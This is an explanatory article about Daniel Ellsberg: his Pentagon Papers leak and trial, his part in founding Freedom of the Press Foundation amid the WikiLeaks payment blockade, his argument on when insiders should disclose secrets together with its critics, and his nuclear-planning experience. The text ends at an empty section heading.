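# Daniel Ellsberg, Freedom of the Press Foundation and the case for whistleblowing

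## Ellsberg's leak and his part in founding Freedom of the Press Foundation

Daniel Ellsberg (1931–2023) was an American military analyst who in 1971 gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret 7,000-page history of US policy in Vietnam. He spent much of his later life campaigning against nuclear weapons and government secrecy. In 2012 he helped found Freedom of the Press Foundation (FPF), a US non-profit that supports publishers and their sources.

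Ellsberg joined the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that advised the US military, in 1959. In 1964 he moved to the Pentagon to work on Vietnam for a senior official, and he later regretted not leaking what he learned there that year. After two years in Vietnam he returned to RAND and worked on the history, which Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had commissioned. Its documents showed that four administrations in a row had deceived the public and Congress about the costs of the war and the odds of success.

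In October 1969 he began photocopying the study with the help of a former RAND colleague, Anthony Russo. Before going to the press, he asked several anti-war senators to put the study into the Congressional Record or hold hearings on it, but none did, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *The Pentagon Papers*. In March 1971 he started passing portions to Neil Sheehan of the New York Times, which ran its first article on 13 June. After three articles the Nixon administration went to court to stop the series. The case reached the Supreme Court in under two weeks, and the justices ruled 6–3 that publication could continue.

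That ruling protected newspapers against prior restraint, meaning a government order that stops speech before it is published, but it did not protect Ellsberg, who had supplied the documents. Prosecutors charged him with twelve felonies, which carried up to 115 years in prison. It was the first time they had used the Espionage Act against a journalist's source.

Despite its name, the Espionage Act of 1917 does not apply only to spies. Among other things, it punishes anyone who wilfully gives national defence information to someone not entitled to receive it, or who wilfully keeps it without authority. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Stop distorting Daniel Ellsberg's legacy to disparage other whistleblowers*, keeping the documents is enough to convict, regardless of the leaker's motive or how much illegality the documents reveal.

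In May 1973 the judge dismissed the case for government misconduct, ending the trial without a verdict. The White House "plumbers", a unit Nixon had formed to stop leaks, had burgled the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist. In MLRC's *Daniel Ellsberg*, the media lawyer George Freeman also cites illegal wiretaps, evidence withheld from the defence and an offer during the trial to make the judge director of the FBI. Freeman thinks the prosecution would otherwise have had an easy case. Ellsberg went free, but no court decided whether the Act could lawfully be applied to a source who informs the public.

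### The payment blockade

The founders of FPF were responding to pressure on WikiLeaks that never went before a judge. In late 2010 WikiLeaks, the publishing site that Julian Assange ran, began to release US State Department cables that an Army analyst, Chelsea Manning, had leaked. Senator Joe Lieberman called on American companies to stop serving the site. Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Bank of America and Western Union then refused to process its donations. No court had found against WikiLeaks, and no legal order obliged the companies to act.

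The refusals cut donations by about 95%, according to ZNetwork's *WikiLeaks supporters plan US foundation to restore funding*, a repost of an April 2012 Guardian report. WikiLeaks suspended much of its publishing in October 2011. *WikiLeaks declares war on banking blockade* (2012), a press release from WikiLeaks and the Freedom of the Press Foundation, repeats the 95% figure and reports that cash reserves fell by more than a million dollars, to under a thousand, by December 2012. These figures come from an organisation appealing for money, but the companies did not dispute that they had cut it off. They all denied any political involvement. A MasterCard spokesman cited a company rule against customers who facilitate illegal acts, and Visa Europe described a suspension while it looked into the nature of WikiLeaks' business.

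Whatever the motive, the First Amendment offered no remedy against the card companies, because it restrains only the government. John Perry Barlow, a former Grateful Dead lyricist who had co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, complained that such firms had "no bill of rights that applies to them – just terms of service". He said EFF had found only one legal route, antitrust law, and could not afford to pursue it. Barlow and Ellsberg wanted a US foundation partly because it would have stronger First Amendment protection than the Wau Holland Foundation, the German charity that then handled most of WikiLeaks' money.

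### How the donation system worked

FPF launched on 17 December 2012 with a simple workaround, which put a new charity between the donor and the publisher.

1. The donor paid FPF by credit card. The card companies were refusing payments to WikiLeaks, and FPF was a separate organisation.
2. The donor used a slider to divide the gift among four outlets. Besides WikiLeaks these were the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents; MuckRock News, which helps people file requests under the Freedom of Information Act; and The UpTake, a citizen-journalism site in Minnesota.
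3. FPF deducted an administrative fee, which Nonprofit Quarterly (2012) put at 8%, and passed the shares on.
4. The donor's bank records showed a gift to FPF and nothing about the split, so they did not reveal whether any of the money had gone to WikiLeaks.

Step 4 mattered because many people were afraid to support WikiLeaks directly, as the journalist Glenn Greenwald, a founding director, wrote in Common Dreams (2012). The bundle also gave FPF some protection. A card company that cut off the new charity would also have cut off an archive of declassified government papers and a local video news site, which would have been much harder to defend in public. FPF planned to replace the other three outlets every two months and to keep WikiLeaks for as long as the processors refused it. Trevor Timm, FPF's executive director, told HuffPost's *Freedom Of The Press Foundation Launches To Support WikiLeaks,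 Increase Transparency* that WikiLeaks' share would pay for journalism, not legal defence.

The first campaign closed on 3 February 2013 with just over $196,000. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Second Campaign Will Support Bureau of Investigative Journalism, Center for Public Integrity* (2013) has the breakdown:

| Where the money went | Approximate sum |
|---|---|
| WikiLeaks | $82,000 |
| National Security Archive | $18,000 |
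| MuckRock News | $16,000 |
| The UpTake | $15,500 |
| FPF itself | $45,000 |
| Fiscal sponsor and card-processing fees (the remainder) | $19,500 |

WikiLeaks therefore received more than three-fifths of the money that reached the four outlets. FPF said it would give out most of its own $45,000 as grants and prizes. Over five years, WikiLeaks received about $500,000 through this channel, or $100,000 a year. That was a substantial sum for a publisher with only a thousand dollars left, but it fell well short of rebuilding its 2010 reserve.

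### What Ellsberg himself did

Accounts of who started FPF do not quite match. In April 2012, eight months before the launch, the Guardian reported that Ellsberg and Barlow were at the forefront of the plan and that supporters were already in talks with Assange. Timm told HuffPost at the launch that the idea had grown out of conversations with Ellsberg and Barlow. Cindy Cohn of EFF, which served as FPF's lawyers, gave a different account in *'An Unmistakable Voice'*, a tribute she wrote for Common Dreams when Ellsberg died. She wrote that Timm started the organisation with help from Rainey Reitman and Micah Lee, all three then EFF employees, along with Greenwald, the film-maker Laura Poitras and a few others. She called Barlow "a driving force" and believes he brought Ellsberg into the conversations. Assange has also claimed some credit for the idea.

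Most of this can be true at once. Ellsberg and Barlow could have supplied the idea and the famous names while younger EFF staff set up the charity. In that case, Ellsberg was fully a founder, though he didn't run the organization.

Ellsberg joined the foundation's board at the launch and served until he died. He and Barlow wrote an article for the launch, extracts of which appeared in Common Dreams. They wrote that the government had classified over 92 million documents in 2011, four times as many as in 2008, and that the Obama Justice Department had prosecuted more whistleblowers under the Espionage Act than all earlier administrations combined. They argued that citizens cannot hold a government to account if they cannot see what it does, so exposing its lies and illegal acts is "a moral responsibility". Publishers, they added, need both money and "secure conduits for anonymously-provided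 documents".

Ellsberg's own notice, *The Freedom of the Press Foundation* (Ellsberg, 2012), was blunter. It asked readers to answer the "attempted financial embargo" with a donation and promised, "They're not going to stop us this time." The following March, he used his position as a director to draw attention to an audio recording FPF had published of Manning's statement to a military court. His Boing Boing post, *A Salute to Bradley Manning, Whistleblower*, used the name by which the public then knew her.

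The only evidence of Ellsberg's private guidance is what colleagues remember. Cohn writes that at an early organising meeting in EFF's San Francisco office, he helped the group work out what the organisation should be and how it should function. She recalls that he was "steadfast" that it should stand up unapologetically for WikiLeaks and Assange. Freedom of the Press Foundation's own tribute called him the "galvanizing force" behind the founding and said that the organisation would not exist without him. Friends wrote both pieces within days of his death, more than ten years after the events. Cohn's account fits FPF's later actions, since it openly named WikiLeaks as its inspiration and included it in the first bundle. But Barlow and Greenwald wanted the same thing, and neither tribute describes a decision that would have gone the other way without Ellsberg.

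### The board's quarrel over WikiLeaks

Four years later, the commitment that Cohn remembers Ellsberg pressing for became the board's hardest problem. In July 2016 WikiLeaks began publishing emails stolen from the Democratic National Committee, and in October it added those of Hillary Clinton's campaign chair, John Podesta. US intelligence agencies attributed both thefts to Russian military intelligence. Donald Trump quoted the emails at his rallies. Xeni Jardin, a journalist and founding director of FPF, complained about this on Twitter, and Assange sent her private messages suggesting that she praise Trump's circle for promoting WikiLeaks. He also told her that if she could not support the organisation FPF had been founded to support, perhaps she should resign.

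The Daily Beast's *Free Press Group Ready to Cut Off WikiLeaks* (2017) gives the fullest account of what followed. One of its two reporters disclosed that he had helped develop what became SecureDrop, now FPF's best-known software, and had sat on FPF's technical advisory panel. The board met nine days after the election. Jardin had assumed that the other directors shared her revulsion, but of those present only Lee agreed that it was time to cut ties. Lee said that it was important to defend publishers one disagrees with, but that this did not entitle WikiLeaks to harass board members without consequences.

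The directors who disagreed had serious arguments. Reitman pointed out that the money came from individual readers, and that FPF would be silencing them. Several directors worried about the precedent, because a press-freedom group that drops a publisher over its politics concedes that only some political content deserves protection. Greenwald thought Assange's rudeness could not be a reason to act, because "we have all felt personally aggrieved by Julian" at some point.

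The board acted on a more mundane point that Lee also made. FPF had opened the channel because of the blockade, and the blockade seemed to be over. An Icelandic firm that processed payments for WikiLeaks had won a lawsuit against the card companies, and The Daily Beast dates the end of the blockade to 2013. Shortly before the meeting, WikiLeaks' donation page was offering card and PayPal payments through the Wau Holland Foundation. The directors agreed to investigate. Jardin, who told The Daily Beast that she had felt unsupported, took leave four days later and resigned on 2 December 2016, citing her health. She had survived cancer and was suffering dangerous side-effects from the treatment.

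The investigation took a year. Timm said a consensus had emerged in October 2017, when the board could find no evidence of a continuing blockade. In a statement that December, Freedom of the Press Foundation said it had unanimously concluded that the blockade was over and "likely has been for some time". The foundation stopped taking donations for WikiLeaks in mid-January 2018 and directed donors to the Wau Holland Foundation.

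Assange rejected the finding. He told Timm that the financial censorship was "ongoing in various ways", as was the litigation over it, and warned that if FPF bowed to political pressure it would become "part of the problem it was designed to solve". Webb (2018) quotes the exchange in *FBI Whistleblower on Pierre Omidyar and His Campaign to Neuter Wikileaks* and sides with Assange. She blames the influence of Pierre Omidyar, the eBay billionaire who had given FPF money and funded The Intercept, where several FPF directors worked. FPF members denied this, and Webb cites financial ties and critics' opinions but nothing that shows Omidyar asked for the decision. In the reply she quotes, Assange does not name a card company that was still refusing payments.

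The evidence seems to support the board's finding, but its timing is harder to defend as neutral. If the blockade ended in 2013, FPF kept an unnecessary channel open for more than three years and looked into the matter only after Assange had fallen out with one of its directors. Timm insisted that agreement with WikiLeaks had never been a condition of FPF's support, but the quarrel plainly prompted the review. The stakes were small by then, because American donors stood to lose only a tax deduction and WikiLeaks' public Bitcoin address had received 4,025 coins, worth about $29 million at November 2017 prices.

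Ellsberg sat on the board throughout, but very little of his own position is on record. The word "unanimously" implies that he accepted the finding, or at least did not vote against it. The Daily Beast lists him among the directors and reports Snowden's disenchantment with WikiLeaks, but attributes no opinion to Ellsberg on Jardin's complaint or on whether to end the donations. Webb counts him among the directors who said nothing when Lee publicly called Assange a "rapist, liar & ally to fascists", though that silence could mean almost anything. Ellsberg did speak about prosecution. In a statement that appears in Vigilance Security Magazine's *Ellsberg*, he called a possible indictment of Assange a "first use" of "the nuclear option" against the First Amendment. FPF took the same position in the statement that ended the donations, so a director could support ending them and still oppose prosecuting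 Assange without contradiction.

### SecureDrop, training and the Ellsberg Chair

By the time of the split, passing on donations had become a minor part of FPF's work. In 2013 it took over the development of SecureDrop, open-source software that lets sources send material to newsrooms with less risk of exposure. That December, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about National Security Agency surveillance, it began raising money for encryption tools for journalists. In FPF's *Crowd-funding Campaign Will Support A Variety of Open-Source Encryption Tools* (2013), Timm called protecting journalists' digital communications "the press freedom fight of the 21st Century".

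The new work aimed to protect sources, who run a greater legal risk than publishers. Donations keep a publisher solvent but do nothing for its sources. The founders had this idea from the start, since Ellsberg and Barlow asked for "secure conduits" in their launch article, months before FPF acquired SecureDrop. Nothing ties Ellsberg to the decision to adopt SecureDrop itself. By late 2017 dozens of newsrooms were running it, including the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Associated Press. FPF then had 15 staff and a budget of $1.5 million a year. It also trains journalists in digital security and keeps a public database of press-freedom incidents in the United States.

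Ellsberg most clearly influenced the later agenda of Freedom of the Press Foundation (FPF) at the end of his life. In one of his last public talks, an audience of more than 200 journalists asked him how the press could better support whistleblowers. He told them to investigate how the secrecy system works and which secrets it keeps. FPF responded in 2023, while he was dying of pancreatic cancer, by announcing the Daniel Ellsberg Chair on Government Secrecy, a full-time staff post. FPF argues in *In honor of a whistleblowing legend* that officials classify almost everything in foreign policy and national security because they face no penalty for classifying too much and a severe one for classifying too little or leaking. The holder of the post would research the problem, help journalists cover it and lobby Congress to change the classification laws and the Espionage Act.

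FPF wanted an endowment so that the post would outlast changes in political fashion. In July 2023 Jack Dorsey, co-founder of the payments company Block, gave $1 million. According to FPF's *Honoring Daniel Ellsberg's legacy*, the gift took the fund from about one-third of its goal to nearly two-thirds, which implies a target of roughly $3 million. Lauren Harper became the first holder of the post in 2024, after a decade at the National Security Archive, one of the four outlets in FPF's first bundle.

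Harper writes a newsletter, The Classifieds, on what officials withhold and how. In March 2026 she reported that the Department of Homeland Security had fired a records officer for lawfully releasing a privacy analysis of Mobile Fortify, one of the department's surveillance apps, to the news site 404 Media. The same month she moderated a panel on the First Amendment with lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute. She has also publicised records that FPF won under the Freedom of Information Act, citing them as evidence that the Trump administration manipulates secrecy rules to control the news. FPF keeps a running catalogue of the administration's secrecy and has sued the Defense Department for information about a media "blacklist", though it is unclear how much of the litigation is Harper's work.

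Legal reform has been slower. In March 2026, FPF collaborated on the event where Representative Rashida Tlaib announced a bill named after Ellsberg to reform the Espionage Act, according to Defending Rights & Dissent's *Newsletter* (2026).

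## When an insider should disclose a secret: Ellsberg's argument

In January 2013, three weeks after FPF launched, Ellsberg e-mailed his fellow directors an essay that he thought potential donors should see. *Secrecy and National Security Whistleblowing*, first published in the journal Social Research in 2010, explains why he thought officials should sometimes break a promise of secrecy and why they almost never do. He admitted that it rambled. It contains no formal test for when to disclose a secret, but a reader can assemble one by taking its arguments in the order an insider would need them.

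### The questions an insider faces

Ellsberg had signed many secrecy agreements as a Marine officer, at RAND and in government, and he did not deny that he broke them. He thought such a promise was weaker than an ordinary one because officials make it before they know what the secrets are, and can't foresee that keeping it might mean hiding a crime or lying to Congress. He argued that an agreement explicitly requiring officials to do either would be illegal and would conflict with the oath every federal official swears to support the Constitution.

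Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, agrees that whether a promise binds people depends partly on its content. In Index on Censorship's *Daniel Ellsberg the original whistleblower* (2021), Ellsberg urged young people to stay open to telling the truth even after promising not to, and to keep their fingers crossed when they make the promise. This advice is harder to accept, because no government could run on promises that nobody meant. Ellsberg knew how this looked to employers. A friend who taught at Harvard asked the incoming class of 1974 how many admired what Ellsberg had done, and nearly all raised their hands. When the friend asked how many would hire him, very few did.

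The insider should then ask whom the secret is being kept from. Officials justify secrecy by pointing to foreign enemies, but Ellsberg thought that most of it protected the officials themselves from Congress, rival agencies and voters, who control budgets and elections. In the summer of 1964, for example, the American public did not know that the United States was running raids on North Vietnam's coast, even though North Vietnam had complained about them publicly.

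The harm must also be grave. Ellsberg's examples are unlawful wars, torture and products that kill their users. He gave most weight to harm that a disclosure could still prevent. He estimated that the United States had produced a case as serious as the Pentagon Papers about every two years since the 1940s.

Proof matters because officials lie well and the public gives them the benefit of the doubt. Ellsberg thought an insider's word would rarely be enough without documents. Colleagues also find the release of documents hardest to forgive, because they can lose their jobs or face prosecution over it.

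Ellsberg wanted dissenting officials who had proof to go to Congress with testimony and documents, preferably while still employed, and to work with the courts and the press as well. Dissenting officials usually argue their case internally or resign without explanation, and he thought both were close to useless. He knew of no official who had done everything he recommended.

Finally, the insider has to be ready to accept the personal consequences. Prison was the most dramatic risk, but Ellsberg wrote at greater length about losing his friends. For at least fifteen years after his trial, all but two or three of his former colleagues refused to be seen in a room with him.

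### Why insiders stay silent

Fear for their careers explains much of officials' silence, but Ellsberg doubted that it explained all of it. An official who receives a high clearance joins an elite that has judged them worthy of trust, and being trusted becomes part of their identity. Ellsberg compared their silence to *omertà*, the Mafia's code of silence. Someone who breaks the code expects shame as well as punishment.

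When Ellsberg's friend Anthony Russo asked whether he knew anyone with access to the Pentagon Papers, Ellsberg said no, though he had them in his office safe. He recalled that the lie came easily because lying to outsiders had long been part of his job.

Ellsberg takes this further in his private notes. *Truth and Consequence*, published in March 2026, draws on fifty years of notebooks he wrote only to work out his own thoughts. His son Michael and his assistant Jan Thomas edited them. *The Moral Architecture of Daniel Ellsberg in Truth and Consequence* (Scott, 2026) includes a note in which he complains that he never heard a colleague ask "Is this right?" They asked whether a policy would work and whether they would get away with it.

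In Current Affairs' *What We Must Learn From "the Most Dangerous Man in America"*, Michael Ellsberg sums up his father's view of organisations by calling them "responsibility-deflecting machines". A note from 1984 describes how this works. Subordinates feel that the team protects them from judgment, so they stop judging themselves. Leaders believe they serve a cause, or voters or shareholders, who leave them no choice. Each group holds the other responsible, and decent people end up carrying out a policy that none of them would have chosen alone.

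Secrecy lets officials who see only part of a policy say that they did not know the rest. Ellsberg found an answer to this excuse in Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and later his armaments minister. Speer held that a person in a position to know who avoids knowing is responsible for what follows. Robert Ellsberg, Daniel's eldest son, writes in the book's foreword that his father copied out a passage from Speer for a lecture in May 1971, a month before the Papers appeared. In it Speer admits, "If I was ignorant, I ensured my own ignorance." Daniel Ellsberg read the passage as an indictment of his own early work on Vietnam.

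He also spent years studying Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale. Milgram told volunteers to give a "learner" in another room increasingly strong electric shocks for each wrong answer. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake, but many volunteers carried on through his cries of pain and even after he fell silent. In his copy of Milgram's book, Ellsberg heavily underlined a variation in which a second actor posed as a fellow volunteer and refused to continue. Real volunteers who saw this were able to refuse too.

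In August 1969 Ellsberg heard a young draft resister, Randy Kehler, tell a meeting that he would soon go to prison. Ellsberg left the room and wept, then asked himself what he could do to end the war if he too were willing to go to prison. He began copying the Pentagon Papers within weeks.

Ellsberg's theory rests mainly on his own experience, and the parallel with Milgram's experiments is imperfect because an official who leaks may lose everything, while a volunteer who walked out of the laboratory lost nothing. But the theory does explain why he spent so much time publicly praising other leakers. If one refusal makes the next easier, a leak can have effects well beyond the policy it exposes.

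### A small chance of preventing a very large harm

Ellsberg did not expect the Pentagon Papers to end the war. In a March 2023 letter to friends, which Common Dreams published, he wrote that he would gladly have accepted life in prison to hasten its end, "unlikely as that seemed (and was)". He argued that when very many lives are at risk, even a slim chance of saving them can outweigh one person's freedom.

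Suppose, for illustration, that a war will kill another 100,000 people, and that an official thinks a leak has a 1% chance of stopping it. On average, the leak would save 1,000 lives (0.01 × 100,000), and one person would lose their liberty. Even with a 0.1% chance, it would save 100 lives on average.

Now suppose that the same leak might wreck peace talks or expose informants, and that this would kill 20,000 people. The answer then depends on how likely that is:

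| Chance that the leak causes the harm | Average deaths caused | Net effect on lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1,000 saved |
| 2% | 400 | 600 saved |
| 5% | 1,000 | none |
| 10% | 2,000 | 1,000 lost |

The prison sentence hardly affects the result, which depends mainly on how two small probabilities compare. An official deciding alone can only guess at either one. The risk of prison also differs morally from the risk of other people's deaths, because Ellsberg could consent to prison for himself but not to death on their behalf.

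Ellsberg knew how easily such reasoning goes wrong, and had named the error the "desperate proposal pattern". In *Ellsberg's "Desperate Proposal Pattern"*, Reifer quotes his description of advisers who call an outcome intolerable, then treat any measure that might avert it as justified, whatever its costs, and no longer see any need to calculate the risks. A leaker who argues only that a war puts many lives at stake makes the same mistake. Ellsberg's argument therefore works only for someone who has seriously tried to estimate the harm a disclosure might do and has held back whatever seems likely to cause it.

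### August 1964 and Katharine Gun

Ellsberg used to tell officials, "Don't do what I did," meaning that he had waited too long. On 4 August 1964, his first full day at the Pentagon, a courier brought him urgent cables from Captain John Herrick, who commanded two American destroyers in the Tonkin Gulf, off North Vietnam. Herrick reported that he was under continuous torpedo attack. Early that afternoon he wrote that many of the torpedoes now seemed doubtful and that freak weather and "overeager sonarmen" might explain the reports. He suggested a complete evaluation before any further action. President Johnson ordered air strikes anyway and announced them on television that night.

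The administration told the public that the evidence of an attack was unequivocal, that the ships had been on a routine patrol in international waters, that nobody had provoked the North Vietnamese and that the United States wanted no wider war. Ellsberg (2003) writes in *Excerpt from Ellsberg's Memoir, Secrets* that he knew within a day or two that each of these claims was false. The destroyers were gathering intelligence, and before the first clash on 2 August one of them had repeatedly sailed within a few miles of the North Vietnamese coast. The coastal raids that officials attributed to South Vietnam were American operations, and later that month Ellsberg carried the plans for them around Washington for signature. Johnson had also used a Canadian diplomat to threaten Hanoi with a wider war. On 7 August, Congress authorised him to use force in South-East Asia, by 416 votes to 0 in the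 House and 88 to 2 in the Senate.

In a 2011 article for Common Dreams, Ellsberg called the attack "unreal", but according to his memoir, he thought that afternoon that some kind of attack had probably taken place, and he wasn't sure until 1971 that none had. The Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2024) also reports that the serious doubts came from later inquiries. A leak that week could have revealed the secret raids and the weak evidence for an attack, but it could not have proved that the attack never happened.

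Wayne Morse, one of the two senators who voted against the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, told Ellsberg that with his documents it would never have left committee. Morse was hardly a neutral judge, but other senators also came to feel misled. The transcripts described in PBS's *Declassified Documents Reveal Doubts in Senate Over Vietnam Intervention* show that committee members who had voted yes regretted it. A bigger problem with Morse's claim is timing, because Congress voted three days after Ellsberg's first full day in the job, before he had seen some of the most damaging papers.

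His case for leaking in the autumn is stronger. By September he had a drawer full of top-secret documents showing that Johnson meant to escalate, and the election was two months away. Even so, a leak might have backfired, because Johnson's opponent, Barry Goldwater, was openly calling for the escalation that Johnson was planning in secret. Ellsberg said that the war "might well have been averted" if he or one of the scores of officials with the same information had spoken out, which is plausible but impossible to verify.

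Ellsberg most regretted that leaking had not even occurred to him. He later explained that he had no precedent to learn from, and he eventually found the example he wished he'd had in Katharine Gun. She was a 28-year-old Mandarin linguist at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to Just Security's *Iraq Dirty Tricks Tale Gets Star Treatment but Big Questions Remain*. On 31 January 2003, seven weeks before the invasion of Iraq, she received an e-mail from the US National Security Agency asking GCHQ to help eavesdrop on members of the UN Security Council, whose votes Washington wanted for a resolution supporting war. About 100 people received the message, Common Dreams (2018) reports, but only Gun leaked it. The Observer published it on 2 March.

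In The Real News Network's *Daniel Ellsberg Pays Tribute to Katharine Gun* (2018), Ellsberg praises Gun for acting within a day or two, on a current document, before the war began. He believed that public anger abroad kept several governments from supporting the resolution and forced Washington to give up on it, though those governments had other reasons to oppose an invasion. Britain went to war without the resolution. Prosecutors later dropped the charges against Gun, and Ellsberg thought this was because the government did not want a court to examine whether the war was legal. The Institute for Public Accuracy's *20 Years Later* quotes him as still calling her leak "more timely and potentially more effective than the Pentagon Papers".

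Daniel Ellsberg's own leak did badly by this standard. The Pentagon Papers ended with the Johnson years, so they could not prove that Richard Nixon was repeating the pattern. Robert Ellsberg writes that most people still believed Nixon was getting out of Vietnam, and voters re-elected him in a landslide seventeen months after the Papers were published.

Ellsberg thought he had helped shorten the war, but only "due to Nixon's illegal responses", as he wrote in a 2023 letter quoted by NPR (2023). Police later arrested the White House plumbers at the Watergate building, and the cover-up ended Nixon's presidency. Robert Ellsberg believes that this effectively ended the war. In a 2011 article, his father gave Congress more of the credit, because its threat to cut off funding in 1972–73 forced a negotiated withdrawal. Either way, the documents did not persuade voters to remove the president who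 was continuing the war. The Watergate events were luck that no insider could have included in an estimate beforehand.

### Is leaking a duty, a permission or a wrong?

Ellsberg's language often implies a duty. He wrote that Robert McNamara and Colin Powell "could and should have" taken their evidence to Congress. He conceded in the next paragraph that they probably could not have imagined doing so, and said he aimed to teach their successors rather than judge the two men. He usually asked serving officials to "consider" disclosure.

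According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022), philosophers often start from the opposite presumption, that public whistleblowing is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning wrong unless something outweighs it. The political philosopher Eric Boot takes this approach in a 2017 paper on how to justify leaks of state secrets. Delmas calls the wrong "political vigilantism," because the leaker crosses the boundary around state secrets to challenge how officials use power. She thinks leaking is permissible on three conditions. The state must be hiding serious wrongdoing or a policy that the public ought to debate, the leaker must try lawful routes first unless they would be useless, and the leaker must take serious precautions against harm. Ellsberg has a good claim to have met all three, since he approached senators before the press and kept some volumes from the newspapers.

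Rahul Sagar, a political theorist, sets a stricter test in his book *Secrets and Leaks* (2013). In Aftergood's (2014) summary, a justified leak must reveal an abuse of public authority, rest on clear evidence, pose no disproportionate threat to public safety, be as limited as possible and come from a named source. Sagar would waive the last condition for gross wrongdoing. He also wants leaks to remain illegal, because no single official can be certain which disclosures will serve the public. Shafer (2014) finds these recommendations impractical and too restrictive. According to the New Statesman's review (2013), Sagar also requires leakers in ordinary cases to be "disinterested", and counts moral conviction against them. This requirement seems wrong, because it is hard to see who would risk life in prison without a strong conviction of some kind. Ellsberg would have failed it, since he leaked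 because he thought the war was a crime.

Sagar's more serious worry is that a leaker makes a decision about national security that nobody elected them to make. Ellsberg could reply that officials who deceive Congress have already taken the decision away from elected representatives, and that a leak gives it back. This reply works well for a disclosure to a Senate committee but less well for one to a newspaper, which foreign governments also read. Ellsberg's appeal to the oath does not settle the matter either. Sagar points out that the Constitution does not specify how far executive secrecy may go, so two officials could both take the oath seriously and reach opposite conclusions. Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Leaks*, calls leaking "moral risk-taking", which seems right because a sincere leaker can still be mistaken.

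Ordinary morality rarely requires people to risk life in prison for strangers. Ellsberg's best argument for such a duty is that insiders are complicit in the wrongs they keep secret. He called wrongful secret-keeping the most widespread form of complicity in wrongdoing. An official who helps to maintain a lie has a stronger obligation to expose it than someone who merely hears about it, and resigning doesn't end the complicity if the official still keeps the secret. This makes a fairly good case for a duty to disclose when the insider has helped to deceive the public and disclosure has a real chance of preventing deaths. When that chance is tiny, disclosure seems permissible but not obligatory.

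In *Whistleblowing, or the Resistance to Institutional Wrongdoing from Within*, Bocchiola and Ceva argue that whistleblowing need not be heroic and can be an ordinary part of holding office, through which institutions examine and correct themselves. Ellsberg also wanted disclosure to become normal. He proposed legal protection for officials who take classified evidence of wrongdoing to congressional committees, which could reduce the number of people who need to risk prison.

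### Aftergood's objections and the secrets Ellsberg would keep

Ellsberg also sent his essay to Steven Aftergood, who directed the Project on Government Secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, and asked for criticism. In their friendly e-mails, published as Ellsberg and Aftergood (2013), Aftergood agreed that the government kept far too many secrets. But he did not believe abuse was the norm, and he thought Ellsberg underestimated how often honest people disagree about what should be secret. He pointed out that Ellsberg himself had kept four volumes of the Papers from the press, as he recalled, to avoid disrupting negotiations. Aftergood argued that if this was prudence and not cowardice, other officials deserved the same credit.

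Ellsberg later replied, in *The Man Who Leaked the Pentagon Papers Is Scared* (Kingsbury, 2023), that Aftergood "greatly underestimates the amount of overclassification". He cited a 1971 expert estimate that only 5% of classified material deserved secrecy when first classified, and only half of one percent a few years later. In his essay, he put the figure for the Pentagon Papers at exactly zero, because prosecutors never identified a passage whose release had damaged national security. That test was weaker than he made it sound, because the trial ended before a verdict and he had already removed the volumes he thought most likely to do harm. The percentages also do not answer Aftergood's point, since an official can sincerely misjudge which documents deserve secrecy.

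Aftergood also thought that leakers should ideally identify themselves and accept the consequences, as Ellsberg had. An anonymous leak gave the public "the Papers without the Ellsberg", which he considered ethically and politically defective. History supports him to some extent, since Nixon's pursuit of a named leaker led to his own downfall. But Sagar notes that requiring names would deter even well-meaning officials, and documents can be convincing whoever supplies them. Ellsberg himself was willing to see an anonymous source win a Pulitzer Prize.

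Ellsberg answered the charge of recklessness less fully. Aftergood condemned WikiLeaks for publishing the names of Afghans who had cooperated with American forces, which exposed them to Taliban revenge. Ellsberg's essay treats the WikiLeaks war logs as the kind of disclosure that should be routine, and it gives no rule for protecting people named in them. Finally, Aftergood complained that the essay offered no political route to the system it proposed. Ellsberg himself had called his proposals "utopian", though some were modest, such as adding a sentence to every secrecy agreement stating that it does not permit lying to Congress or a court. He promised Aftergood a full reply, but the published correspondence ends there.

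Ellsberg proposed keeping criminal penalties for disclosing communications intelligence, nuclear weapons data and the identities of clandestine agents. For other leaks, officials would face only workplace penalties, and most documents would become public automatically after about three years. He made an exception for evidence of crimes, even in the three protected categories. Gun's leak would have needed this exception, because the e-mail she disclosed concerned communications intelligence.

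Ellsberg applied such limits to the diplomatic volumes. He gave them only to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, so that elected officials could read about the negotiations without the other side reading about them in the newspapers. In 2011 he wrote that the Senate should have released the volumes by the time the war ended in 1975.

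## Nuclear war plans: the secrets Ellsberg copied but did not publish

Besides the diplomatic volumes, Ellsberg held back almost all of the thousands of pages about American planning for nuclear war that he had also copied in 1969. He thought they mattered more than the Vietnam study. By his own test they were his strongest case for disclosure, because the possible harm was enormous, the public knew almost nothing about it, and he had documents.

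### What he learned as a planner

At RAND, Ellsberg worked on how to stop a Soviet surprise attack from destroying America's nuclear forces. He visited bases across the Pacific to ask how commanders would react to an order to attack, or to something that looked like one. He found that President Eisenhower had secretly authorised senior regional commanders to use nuclear weapons if they lost contact with Washington or the president was incapacitated. Some of these commanders had passed the authority to officers below them.

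In Fresh Air's *Remembering Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers* (2023), Ellsberg recalls a base commander at Kunsan, South Korea, who said he would send up his nuclear-armed planes if he thought they were in danger. The pilots were supposed to circle and return unless they received an order to attack. The commander thought most of them would, but said that if one went ahead, "they might as well all go". According to UMass Amherst's *Nuclear Weapons*, Ellsberg alerted the Kennedy White House to the delegation of nuclear authority, and Kennedy decided to continue it.

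In the spring of 1961 Ellsberg drafted a question for the White House to put to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, about how many people would die if the United States carried out its plan for general war. The Chiefs answered with a graph, and their answer to a follow-up question brought the total to about 600 million. The Vindicator's *Source of Pentagon Papers calls for more leaks* describes the plan as a first strike on every major Soviet and Chinese city, which the United States would launch if the Soviets invaded West Berlin or Yugoslavia. The estimate excluded anyone the Soviets might kill in retaliation, and Ellsberg said it also excluded deaths from fire. He had assumed that the military had never worked out the consequences. "The shock was to realize that the Joint Chiefs knew," he says in a profile that Bunk excerpts.

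### What the declassified records confirm

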